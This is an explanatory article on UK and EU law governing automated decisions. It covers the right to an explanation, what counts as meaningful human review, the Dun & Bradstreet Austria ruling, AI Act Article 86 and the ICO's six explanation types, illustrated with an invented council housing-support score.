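# Explaining automated decisions in context, and what makes human review meaningful

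## What are automated decisions, explanations and human review?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system reaches by evaluating data about them. A bank makes one when it refuses a loan because of a credit score. An employer may make one when its software rejects job applications, as may a public authority when it uses a model to award benefits or process visa applications. Data protection law, the body of rules on how organisations may use information about people, gives the person affected some rights to learn something about how the computer reached the result, respond to it, and ask for a human to review it. The value of those rights depends on what counts as an explanation or a human review, and the legislation leaves both fairly open.

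In law, the person affected by a decision is the "data subject", though "affected person" is plainer. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller", and it is responsible for the decision even if it bought the software from someone else.

Take an invented case. A council gives emergency housing support and scores each request with a formula:

score = 10 × number of children + 0.5 × rent as a percentage of income + 15 if there is an arrears notice

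The council's analysts fitted the weights to past awards, so the formula roughly reproduces caseworkers' past decisions, including their mistakes. The council refuses any request that scores under 40. One applicant's file shows one child, a rent share of 44% and no arrears notice. The score is 10 + 22 + 0 = 32, so the council refuses the request.

The law puts this sum in the same class as machine learning, even though a clerk could do it on paper. According to *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator, the ICO (whose functions a 2025 Act transfers to a new Information Commission), a system can fall under the rules on automated decisions without any complex algorithm or AI. An organisation that uses generative AI to summarise a meeting will in most cases be outside the rules, because nothing of consequence happens to anyone as a result.

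The housing score is also a form of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Profiling is a separate step from making a decision. The ICO gives the example of an insurer that analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as safe or unsafe, turns the class into a risk score and uses the score to set the premium. Producing the score is profiling. Setting the premium is an automated decision if no person is meaningfully involved.

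Under the ICO's guidance, the special rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and it is solely automated. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or affects them to a similar degree, as refusing emergency housing support clearly does. It is solely automated if no human takes a meaningful part. The ICO advises organisations to consider these conditions together, since an organisation that misidentifies the decision will look for human involvement at the wrong point in the process.

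### Deciding, recommending and sorting

The same formula can be used to decide, recommend or sort. The system decides if the council's computer sends the refusal letter as soon as the score comes out at 32. It recommends if a caseworker sees "32, refuse" on a screen and then chooses. It sorts if the council uses the score only to put requests into a fast queue and a slow one, and a caseworker assesses every request from scratch.

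On paper, only the first is solely automated, but in practice the distinctions are less clear. A caseworker with two minutes per file may sign whatever the screen shows, out of haste or automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A low override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, can be a first sign of this, but it can also mean that the system is usually right.

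Sorting cases into queues is often harmless, but it can itself amount to a decision. The ICO describes a hospital whose system uses arriving patients' symptoms, medical history and demographic indicators to classify them by urgency. If the hospital triages on that classification without meaningful human involvement, the ICO treats the triage as an automated decision, whatever a doctor does later. The housing queue could also count as an automated decision, because for a family due to lose its home on Friday, three weeks in the slow queue has much the same effect as a refusal.

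### System-level and case-level explanations

A request to explain a decision can mean two things. The first is a system-level explanation, which describes how the system works in general: its purpose, the data it uses, its logic, how the organisation tested it and where it is unreliable. For the council, this would cover the formula, the threshold of 40 and the use of past awards to set the weights. It is the same for every applicant, and the council could publish it before anyone applies.

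A case-level explanation gives the reasons the system reached this result for this person. The applicant scored 10 points for one child, 22 for rent and none for arrears, and fell 8 points short. This formula is simple enough that anyone who has it and the applicant's file can work out the case-level explanation from the system-level one. That isn't possible with a model of several thousand parameters, so the organisation has to produce the case-level explanation separately.

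One form of case-level explanation is the counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. The applicant would have scored 42 with a second recorded child, 47 with an arrears notice, or exactly 40 with a rent share of 60%, the same single child and no notice. All three statements are true, but some are much more useful than others to a person who wants to know what to do next.

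Feature attribution divides the output among the inputs to show how much each one contributed. Even in a formula this simple, the division depends on the point of comparison. If the comparison is with a score of zero, rent contributed the most, 22 of the refused applicant's 32 points. An applicant with two children, a rent share of 50% and no notice would score 45. The refused applicant scored 13 points less than that, 10 because of the number of children and 3 because of rent, so the number of children is the main reason for the difference.

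None of these explanations can show that the information in the file is correct. If the applicant has two children but the council's records list only one, the refusal is a mistake even though the arithmetic is correct and each explanation describes the formula accurately.

### Human involvement and human intervention

People can enter the process at two points. Human involvement is a person's part in taking the decision, before the organisation applies it. Human intervention is a person's review of a solely automated decision after it is made, at the request of the affected person. In everyday talk, "a human in the loop" covers both, which is unhelpful because they have different legal effects. If human involvement is meaningful under the tests used by courts and regulators, the special rules for solely automated decisions do not apply. Otherwise they do, and human intervention is one of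 their requirements.

Data protection law lets an applicant demand a human review if a computer alone refused the application. If a caseworker properly considered the application before refusing it, these provisions don't apply, and the applicant has to use the council's ordinary complaint or appeal routes. This is slightly perverse, though it makes sense if the caseworker really did consider the file. It also gives organisations a reason to overstate what their staff do.

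A reviewer who reruns the formula on the same file gets 32 again and confirms the refusal. Asking the applicant about the household would reveal the missing second child, which raises the score to 42.

### From the French statute of 1978 to Article 22

The law on automated decisions is older than most of the technology. France's data protection statute of January 1978 barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Administrative and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The statute also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. It contains most of the later law in outline, including the troublesome word "sole".

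The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the idea to the other member states. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or significant effects and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for instance on their performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. A directive requires governments to pass their own laws, so the details varied by country.

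The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly across the EU since May 2018, sets out its rule on solely automated decisions in Article 22. *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, shows the current wording beside the proposed changes. Paragraph 1 of Article 22 gives the affected person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision is significant. Paragraph 2 makes three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Another paragraph restricts the use of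 special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion, to cases of explicit consent or substantial public interest.

Lawyers argued for years over whether a "right not to be subject to" something is a right the person must invoke or a prohibition that binds the controller from the start. The difference matters in practice because few people object to a process they have never heard of. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it is a prohibition, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, accordingly describes the present law as a general ban with listed exceptions.

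A public authority may not be able to use all of these exceptions. The contract exception does not apply here because housing support is not a contract. Consent is doubtful too, because according to the GDPR's recitals people can seldom consent freely to an authority that holds power over them. That leaves the exception for decisions authorised by law, so an EU counterpart of the council would need legislation authorising its formula before it could rely on the formula alone to make decisions.

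### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

When the UK left the EU, it kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22 prohibited significant decisions that were solely automated, with three exceptions. A UK controller may now make such decisions on most lawful grounds, provided that it puts safeguards in place.

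Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The old Article 22 had no such definition.

Article 22B keeps something close to the old prohibition for special category data. If the council adds 10 points for a disability, the decision rests partly on health data, which is enough to trigger the stricter rule. The council may then leave the decision to the formula only if the applicant has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data on which it rests, or if there are reasons of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also rules out solely automated significant decisions where the decision-maker relies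 on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using data in listed situations such as preventing crime or responding to emergencies.

Article 22C contains the safeguards. The controller must have measures that give the affected person information about the decision (how much is a separate question) and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Under these rules, the council does not need a law that specifically authorises automation to let its original formula refuse people, but it must provide these safeguards.

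Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may make regulations, subject to approval by both Houses of Parliament, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement and kinds of decision that do or do not count as similarly significant. Ministers can also add safeguards or rule that a given measure fails to satisfy Article 22C, but they cannot use that power to amend Article 22C itself. The first two powers matter more. For example, a regulation that declared some light check to be meaningful would take every decision with such a check outside the safeguards, without a new Act.

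The police and the intelligence services have separate versions of these rules. For law enforcement, a decision is significant only if it has adverse effects. The police may also withhold the safeguards for listed reasons, such as protecting an investigation, so long as they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services have a much looser test, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the result. An officer's opportunity to intervene would take a decision outside that definition even if the officer never used it, which should not be the case under Article 22A.

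### The EU proposal to amend Article 22

The EU may also loosen its own rule, though by less. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and privacy law that would change Article 22 in two ways. First, the opening would no longer refer to a right. Instead, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" but "only where" one of the three existing grounds applies. Second, the contract ground would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

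The first change is partly formal, since "only where" still excludes decisions outside the three grounds. AK Europa nevertheless reads it as a move away from the general ban, and EDRi objects that the present structure, which states the right first, protects people from significant decisions made without meaningful oversight. They have a point, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and it is less clear that they would read the conditions of a permission the same way.

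The second change matters more. Today, a lender that employs loan officers has trouble arguing that a fully automated refusal is "necessary" for a contract, since its staff could make the decision. Under the Commission's wording, having staff who could decide would no longer count against the lender. In its position paper on the package, EDRi (2026) predicts that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention as a formality. This prediction is consistent with the proposed text, but it fits public benefits less well because those decisions rely on legal authorisation, a ground the proposal doesn't change.

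The EU's data protection regulators, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, replied in February 2026. Their press release, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), has one sentence on automated decisions, in which they say the changes need clarification to make them "meaningful and legally sound". They used their strongest language on a different part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data, which they urged legislators not to adopt.

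Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, backed away from the first change early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which covers a leaked Council compromise text, welcomed what looked like the removal of the new structure for Article 22. The Council's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms the removal. In it, the presidency, the member state then chairing the talks, wrote that its text preserved a prohibition with limited exemptions and the "rights-based nature" of the provision.

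The second change fared better in the Council of the EU's draft of 22 June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The draft includes a recital (an explanatory paragraph that guides interpretation) under which a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the controller should use the least intrusive one. The controller would therefore still have to compare automated systems with each other, but no longer with a person.

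Governments did not adopt that draft in June. AAVIT, a Czech association that had campaigned for changes to the package, reports that the item came off the agenda after eight member states led by Germany asked for more time. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that national ambassadors tried again and failed on 7 October, then agreed a mandate on 21 October. Rijo describes late changes on trade secrets and the burden on small companies, but does not mention any to Article 22. The Council's position is therefore most likely still the one in the June draft, which keeps the right intact and reads contractual necessity more loosely, although governments had four months to adjust the wording.

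Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has its own position. In late October it had none, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In March, EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such simplification packages before the end of 2026. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies in the EU as it has since 2018.

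## What must people be told about an automated decision?

A UK organisation that makes significant, solely automated decisions must tell people about them when it collects their data, when they ask, and when it makes a decision. EU law also imposes the first two duties, but no article of the GDPR expressly requires a controller to send an explanation with the decision itself.

These duties do little for someone whose case a caseworker properly considered. That person can still get a copy of their data, but the duty to explain the logic applies to solely automated decisions. The GDPR requires that explanation "at least in those cases", which leaves room for controllers to explain other decisions too but doesn't clearly oblige them to.

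### At collection, on request and with the decision

Article 13 covers data that a controller collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency. Under both, the controller must disclose that it makes automated decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences for the person. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance, explains that a controller must give this notice when it collects data from the person, but has a reasonable period, of at most a month, if the data come from another source.

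Only a system-level explanation is possible at this stage, because there is no result to explain yet. The ICO gives the example of an online retailer that decides automatically whether to offer credit. When customers sign up, the retailer gives them all the same brief summary, which says that it will look at their past behaviour and transactions and run a soft credit check, and links to more detail. As they shop, it shows short notices about how it will use particular purchases to set their credit terms.

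Article 15, the right of access, lets anyone ask a controller whether it is using data about them and receive a copy of that data. They can also get information about automated decisions, which the article describes in the same words as Articles 13 and 14. A person can make the request after the decision, when the controller could explain the individual result, but lawyers disagreed for eight years about whether it has to.

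The ICO's draft tells controllers that they "should" answer an access request with information on automated decisions they have already made about the person. This wording does not mark a legal requirement, since the regulator uses "must" to separate those from good practice, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

The UK's Article 22C requires controllers to give people information about a decision after making it. The ICO reads this as a duty to explain the decision in the person's own case, even if they haven't asked. The duty is new, and Erskine-Fox (2026) points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply retroactively. If a council refused someone by automated decision in January 2026, that person has to rely on the older rules.

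In the EU, by contrast, a person who wants the reasons usually has to know that they can ask for them. They are supposed to learn this from the notice given when their data was collected, but that may have been a paragraph in a privacy policy two years earlier.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR guaranteed people only a general account of how an automated system works. They preferred to call this a "right to be informed", rather than the "right to explanation" that many commentators said the GDPR would create while organisations were preparing for it. They distinguished explanations of a system from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it.

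Wachter and colleagues based part of their argument on Recital 71. Article 22(3) does not list explanation among the safeguards for a solely automated decision. The recital adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", but recitals do not create obligations on their own. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed putting the right to an explanation in the article, but the final text has it only in the recital. Wachter and colleagues inferred that legislators had considered a binding right and decided against it.

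The rest of the argument concerned timing. Controllers give the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before any decision exists, so "the logic involved" in those articles can only mean the logic of the system. Article 15 uses the same phrase and also refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests consequences still to come. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the phrase means the same in all three articles.

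Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the binding text of Articles 13 to 15 already contained the right, whatever it was called, and that the recital only had to help interpret that text. On their reading, information is "meaningful" if it means something to the person who receives it, who is probably not a programmer, and helps that person use their rights, including the right to contest the decision. A description too general to help anyone contest a decision would fail that test.

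They also doubted that the system can be separated from the decision. A computer model normally gives the same output for the same input, so a full account of the model, together with a person's data, already contains the explanation of that person's result. This is true of the housing formula but, for a large machine learning model, only in principle, so this argument is weaker than the one from purpose. The argument from timing works well for Article 13 but less well for Article 15, because many people only think of requesting their data once something has gone wrong.

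### The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of this dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a phone contract of €10 a month to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

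CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had told her only that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that CK could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at her score. The decision became final, but the agency told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused because it said the agency had already complied.

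CK challenged the city's refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed, at a minimum, the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. She had reason to check, because the information she had received showed a very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal showed the opposite.

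The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires. (Since the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency's score may count as the decision if another company draws strongly on it, so the agency itself can owe the explanation.) The judges first compared the wording in different EU languages. "Meaningful" is translated as useful in Dutch, relevant in Romanian and important in Polish, and they decided that the information should be all three. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles", and these became the core of the ruling.

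The Court of Justice then relied on the purpose of the right to decide what kind of explanation it covers. In its view, Article 15 applies to automated decisions mainly so that people can express a view on the decision and contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons. The Court cited Recital 71 and concluded that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result.

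The judges used the recital to interpret Article 15, which is binding, much as Selbst and Powles had proposed. They did not treat the recital itself as a source of obligations, so the ruling is consistent with some of what Wachter and colleagues had argued about it. A person in the EU can now demand an explanation of how a solely automated, significant decision was reached in their own case.

That explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" rules out a description of how such systems usually work, or an account that doesn't fit the result. If the agency had really rated CK as a bad risk, it had to explain how it reached that rating and why that rating differed from the one it had sent her. Similarly, if the council's published formula gives 15 points for an arrears notice but the software gives 10 because someone mistyped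 the weight, an explanation based on the published formula would be clear but wrong.

### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice also held that the person must at least be able to understand which of their data the system used. A controller does not meet its duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot avoid this duty by claiming that its system is too complicated to explain.

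This rules out overwhelming people with documents, but it also means that CK had no automatic right to everything on the expert's list. The difference is small for the council because its formula is simple. A letter that set out the formula alongside the applicant's own figures would probably be enough. The formula alone would not be, because the applicant would have to guess which figures the council had used.

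Under the judgment, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is one way to explain a score without the formula, and it is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use that term.

The judges allowed this kind of explanation but did not require it. They also gave no rule for choosing among counterfactuals. With three inputs, the council can list what would have happened if each had been different. A credit agency with several hundred inputs can't, and it may be tempted to choose a true counterfactual that depends on a change the person could never make, or one that avoids an embarrassing factor.

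The harder problem is checking whether an explanation is true, since a short one in plain language is easier to understand than a formula but harder to verify. The Vienna court had argued that the right would be worthless if controllers could give false information without anyone noticing. The Court of Justice only partly answered this concern. The general right of access entitles people to a copy of their data, which they can check, and CK could demand the credit profile that the agency had actually sent to the operator. She noticed the problem only because her score contradicted the refusal so badly. A false explanation that fit the refusal would look correct, and finding the mistake would take someone with access to the system.

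*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied this ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that complied.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy, and that defence has some merit. A scoring method can be worth money because competitors don't have it, and a list of comparison scores contains other people's data. Under the GDPR's recitals, access should not harm trade secrets or the rights of others, but protecting these should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

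The Court of Justice ruled that the data protection authority or a court, not the controller, makes the final decision on what to disclose. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give them the disputed material. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much of it the person gets. It considers whether disclosure would go further than the person needs to use their rights effectively.

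The weighing has to happen case by case. Austria's data protection statute generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The judges held that EU law does not allow such a rule because it fixes the result in advance.

Read literally, the judgment obliges a company to submit its secrets to the authority whenever it wants to withhold something. Companies seem more likely to send a thin explanation and wait to see whether the person complains, which most people won't do. Still, many useful explanations reveal very little. Telling someone that having a second child would have changed the result doesn't give a competitor the model's weights, though someone who collected enough such statements could begin to reconstruct them.

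The same reasoning applies to public authorities that buy their software. If a council tells an applicant that its supplier considers the material confidential, that is a reason for an authority or court to look at the material, but the council has still not answered the applicant.

### What the ruling is worth in the UK

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not bind UK courts. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, they need not follow decisions the Court of Justice has made since the end of 2020, but they may have regard to them where relevant. A UK claimant could therefore rely on the ruling only as persuasive authority.

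A UK court would have good reasons to follow the ruling. The UK's Article 15 still contains the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The ruling's main argument, that people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it, also applies in the UK because Article 22C preserves the right to contest.

The same article contains the best argument against following it. Parliament has now created a separate duty to give people information about decisions taken about them, so a court could hold that Article 15 no longer needs to be interpreted so broadly to provide that information. Such a ruling would make little difference to most people refused after 5 February 2026, as long as the courts accept the ICO's reading of Article 22C, but it would matter more to people refused earlier.

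### What the ICO expects of a decision notice

According to the ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation must explain the actual outcome for the person, and repeating its privacy notice is not enough. The information must be clear and accessible and help the person understand the decision. It must explain how the organisation reached the decision, state the decision's actual impact and give a concise rationale specific to that person.

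The ICO also says that a notice should cover which factors contributed, whether the decision involved profiling, and whether data from another controller influenced it. For a loan, it suggests that an applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and what risk factors it identified. It also recommends a system that keeps an audit trail of the key decision points. An organisation must be able to reconstruct a decision in order to explain it.

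The organisation must tell people how to use their other rights under Article 22C, and should do this when it gives them the decision. If someone uses these rights, the organisation must act without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests.

The draft is not quite consistent about what is compulsory. Organisations "should" explain how and why they reached the decision about the person, but later they "must" give the concise rationale. The core reason is probably compulsory, with the level of detail depending on context, but the final version ought to make that clear.

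The ICO had not published final guidance by mid-November 2026. It published the draft on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September, with its powers unchanged, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November the regulator, which still uses the initials ICO, listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. It is also preparing a statutory code of practice on the subject, which, Rijo notes, it will take into account when enforcing the law.

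The duty in Article 22C applies whatever happens to the draft guidance, so an organisation can't wait for the final version before explaining its decisions.

### Two letters to the housing applicant

Suppose the council's computer refuses the applicant with a score of 32 and sends this letter:

> Thank you for applying for emergency housing support. We assess applications using a scoring system that considers your household and your finances, in line with previous awards. After careful consideration, we cannot help you this time because you did not reach the required score. Our privacy notice explains how we use your information.

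The letter does not comply, although it contains no false statement about the formula. The council could send the same letter to every refused applicant, so it is a system-level explanation, with little detail. "Careful consideration" suggests that a person read the application, but nobody did. The letter does not include the score, the data behind it, or any information about how to challenge the result. It resembles the "equal weighting" that CK received.

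A letter along these lines should comply with Article 22C as the ICO's draft interprets it:

> We have refused your application of 9 November for emergency housing support, so we will not help with your housing costs under this scheme. A computer made this decision, and no member of our staff considered your application. The computer used information about you to give you a score, which is a form of profiling, and it refuses anyone who scores under 40. You scored 32. You got 10 points for children, because our housing records show one child in your household and each child counts for 10 points. You got 22 points for rent, because your application form shows that your rent last month was 44% of your income and each 1% counts for half a point. You got no points for arrears, because we have no record of an arrears notice, which would count for 15 points. We did not use information from any other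 organisation. With two children in our records, you would have scored 42 and we would have accepted your application. Please tell us if any of this is wrong or out of date, or if there is something we should know. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, and they can change it. You can also challenge the decision for any other reason. You can call or write to the housing team at the address above. We will reply as soon as possible, and within one month. If you may lose your home before then, please tell us and we will deal with your case first.

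The line about the housing records is the most useful. An applicant with two children will see the mistake at once and can correct it with a phone call. The applicant couldn't spot the mistake from the first letter, and would probably conclude that the council had looked at the family's real situation and decided it wasn't bad enough.

The second letter leaves out two of the counterfactuals from the council's formula. An arrears notice would also have changed the result, but saying so comes close to advising someone to stop paying the rent. The letter includes the points, so the applicant can still work this out. Neither the ICO's draft nor the Court of Justice settles whether the council may leave out the sentence itself. As a public authority, the council may also have a separate duty under administrative law to give the applicant reasons.

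### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, also gives people a right to an explanation. It does not bind a UK council that decides about UK residents, but it goes further than the GDPR in one respect. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that the right covers decisions based on a system's output even when a human is involved. If a caseworker saw "32, refuse" and made a genuine decision, the GDPR gives the applicant no right to an explanation of the score's logic, but Article 86 could.

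A person can use this right if they are subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects and consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation that used the system to make the decision, must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR will usually take precedence for solely automated decisions.

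Article 86 covers the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. These include systems for recruitment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, including those for credit scoring and public benefits eligibility. The council's formula probably falls outside the Act, which applies only to systems that infer how to produce their output. Once the analysts have fixed the weights, the formula just adds up points. The GDPR has no such requirement, so the applicant could have a right to an explanation under the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

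On the Act's wording, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, though this is less clear than it should be. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. These rules are Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out. The amending regulation does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in *Article 113* makes no exception for it.

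A deployer can argue in response that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027, because the provision that classifies these systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators moved many other dates but chose not to move this one.

The deployer's other answer is stronger. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 111 refers to the whole regulation, which on its face includes Article 86. An EU authority with a benefits system already running could therefore argue, with support from the text, that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until 2030.

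A Bulgarian court raised the first questions about Article 86 long before any of these dates. *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) describes how a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the automatic calculation of the charges fell under Article 86. The Sofia District Court referred 17 questions to the Court of Justice in November 2024. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) counted two pending cases that invoked the article and argued in May that neither could succeed on that basis yet. The Bulgarian dispute is also an odd test of the article because calculating a phone bill is not among the uses in Annex III.

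## How should an explanation vary with the kind of decision?

An applicant refused housing needs to know why the council said no. A patient with a suspected stroke would probably find it more useful to know whether the diagnosis is reliable and what happens next. In 2020 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, guidance on fitting the explanation to the decision. It sorts explanations into six types and lists five factors that affect which types people need most.

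Organisations don't have to follow the ICO's guidance. The introduction to *Part 2*, which covers the practical side, describes it as good practice and not a statutory code. The guidance also predates Article 22C, so organisations have to look to the ICO's 2026 draft for that duty. But the older guidance covers decisions that a person makes with support from AI, which the rules on solely automated decisions do not. Its six types also work for systems that don't use AI, such as the housing formula. Jisc, which provides digital services to UK universities and colleges, suggested in its consultation response that organisations could use them for most systems that handle large amounts of data.

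### Six types of explanation

According to the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. For the housing applicant, it consists of the score, where the points came from and the threshold. A data explanation covers what information about the person the system used and where the organisation got it. For instance, the number of children came from the housing records and the rent share from the application form. A data explanation can also cover the data used to develop the system, which here is the council's past awards.

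A responsibility explanation covers who developed and runs the system, who is accountable for it, and whom to contact for a human review. The council would name its team of analysts and the manager in charge of the scheme, and give the housing team's phone number.

A fairness explanation describes what the organisation did to avoid bias and whether it treated this person equitably. The ICO suggests showing whether someone similar, but of a different ethnicity or gender, would have had the same result. The council could always say yes, because its formula uses neither ethnicity nor gender, but that may not prove the decision was fair.

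A safety and performance explanation covers how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is. The ICO accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for one individual, but the organisation can still give test results and error rates. These figures can mislead if the test is poorly chosen. If the council reported how often its formula agrees with past awards, the figure would look good but be weak evidence of performance, because the analysts fitted the formula to those awards.

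Finally, an impact explanation tells people what a decision could mean for them and how the organisation has considered the system's effects on individuals and society. The ICO thinks it often works best before the decision, when people can still choose whether to take part. Someone who needs emergency housing support has little choice, but would still want to know whether a refusal rules out applying again.

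Each type of explanation has an outcome-based form, which is a case-level explanation, and a process-based form, which is roughly a system-level one but also covers how the organisation managed the project. Responsibility explanations are almost entirely about process.

The longer of the two letters to the housing applicant contained a rationale, the data and their sources, a contact for review and one sentence on impact, but nothing on fairness or performance. Whether it should have covered those depends on what the applicant wants the explanation for. A rationale helps people challenge a decision or change something before they apply again. Information about testing can also support a challenge, but the first purpose the ICO lists for it is reassurance, which a person with a mistake in their file doesn't need.

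### Four factors in three cases

The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists domain, impact, data, urgency and audience. Domain is the sector or setting, which the ICO considers perhaps the most important factor. Impact, which is also the name of one of the six types, is how much the decision affects the person and society. The data factor concerns whether the system uses physical facts such as a scan or social ones such as spending, and whether the person can change them. Urgency is how soon someone must act on the result. Audience is who receives the explanation and what they already know, which the next section covers.

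The table applies these factors to three decisions. The bottom row shows roughly what kind of explanation an organisation would choose if it followed the ICO's advice.

| | Acute stroke diagnosis | Housing refusal | Shopping recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Emergency medicine, where safety is the main concern | Public support, where people may worry about unequal treatment | Online retail, where people expect little explanation |
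| Impact | Possible death or disability | Possible loss of a home | Usually trivial |
| Data | A brain scan, which the patient cannot change | Household records, which may be wrong or out of date | Past purchases, which reflect the shopper's own choices |
| Urgency | Minutes | Days | None |
| Types to put first | Safety and performance, impact | Rationale, data, responsibility, fairness | A brief rationale, responsibility |

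In the stroke case, all four factors support the same kind of explanation. The ICO expects people facing an urgent decision to want to know its consequences and to hear that the system is safe. It also thinks people are less likely to dispute a result based on biological data, and that some would rather leave the reasoning to a doctor.

The ICO's *Task 1*, on choosing types of explanation, gives the example of a system that helps a radiologist find cancer in scans. It ranks explanations of rationale and responsibility first, partly because an accurate rationale supports the radiologist's own judgment. Safety and performance also rank high because such a system can fail unexpectedly on an unfamiliar image. The patient may get a shorter explanation than the radiologist, or get the full one later.

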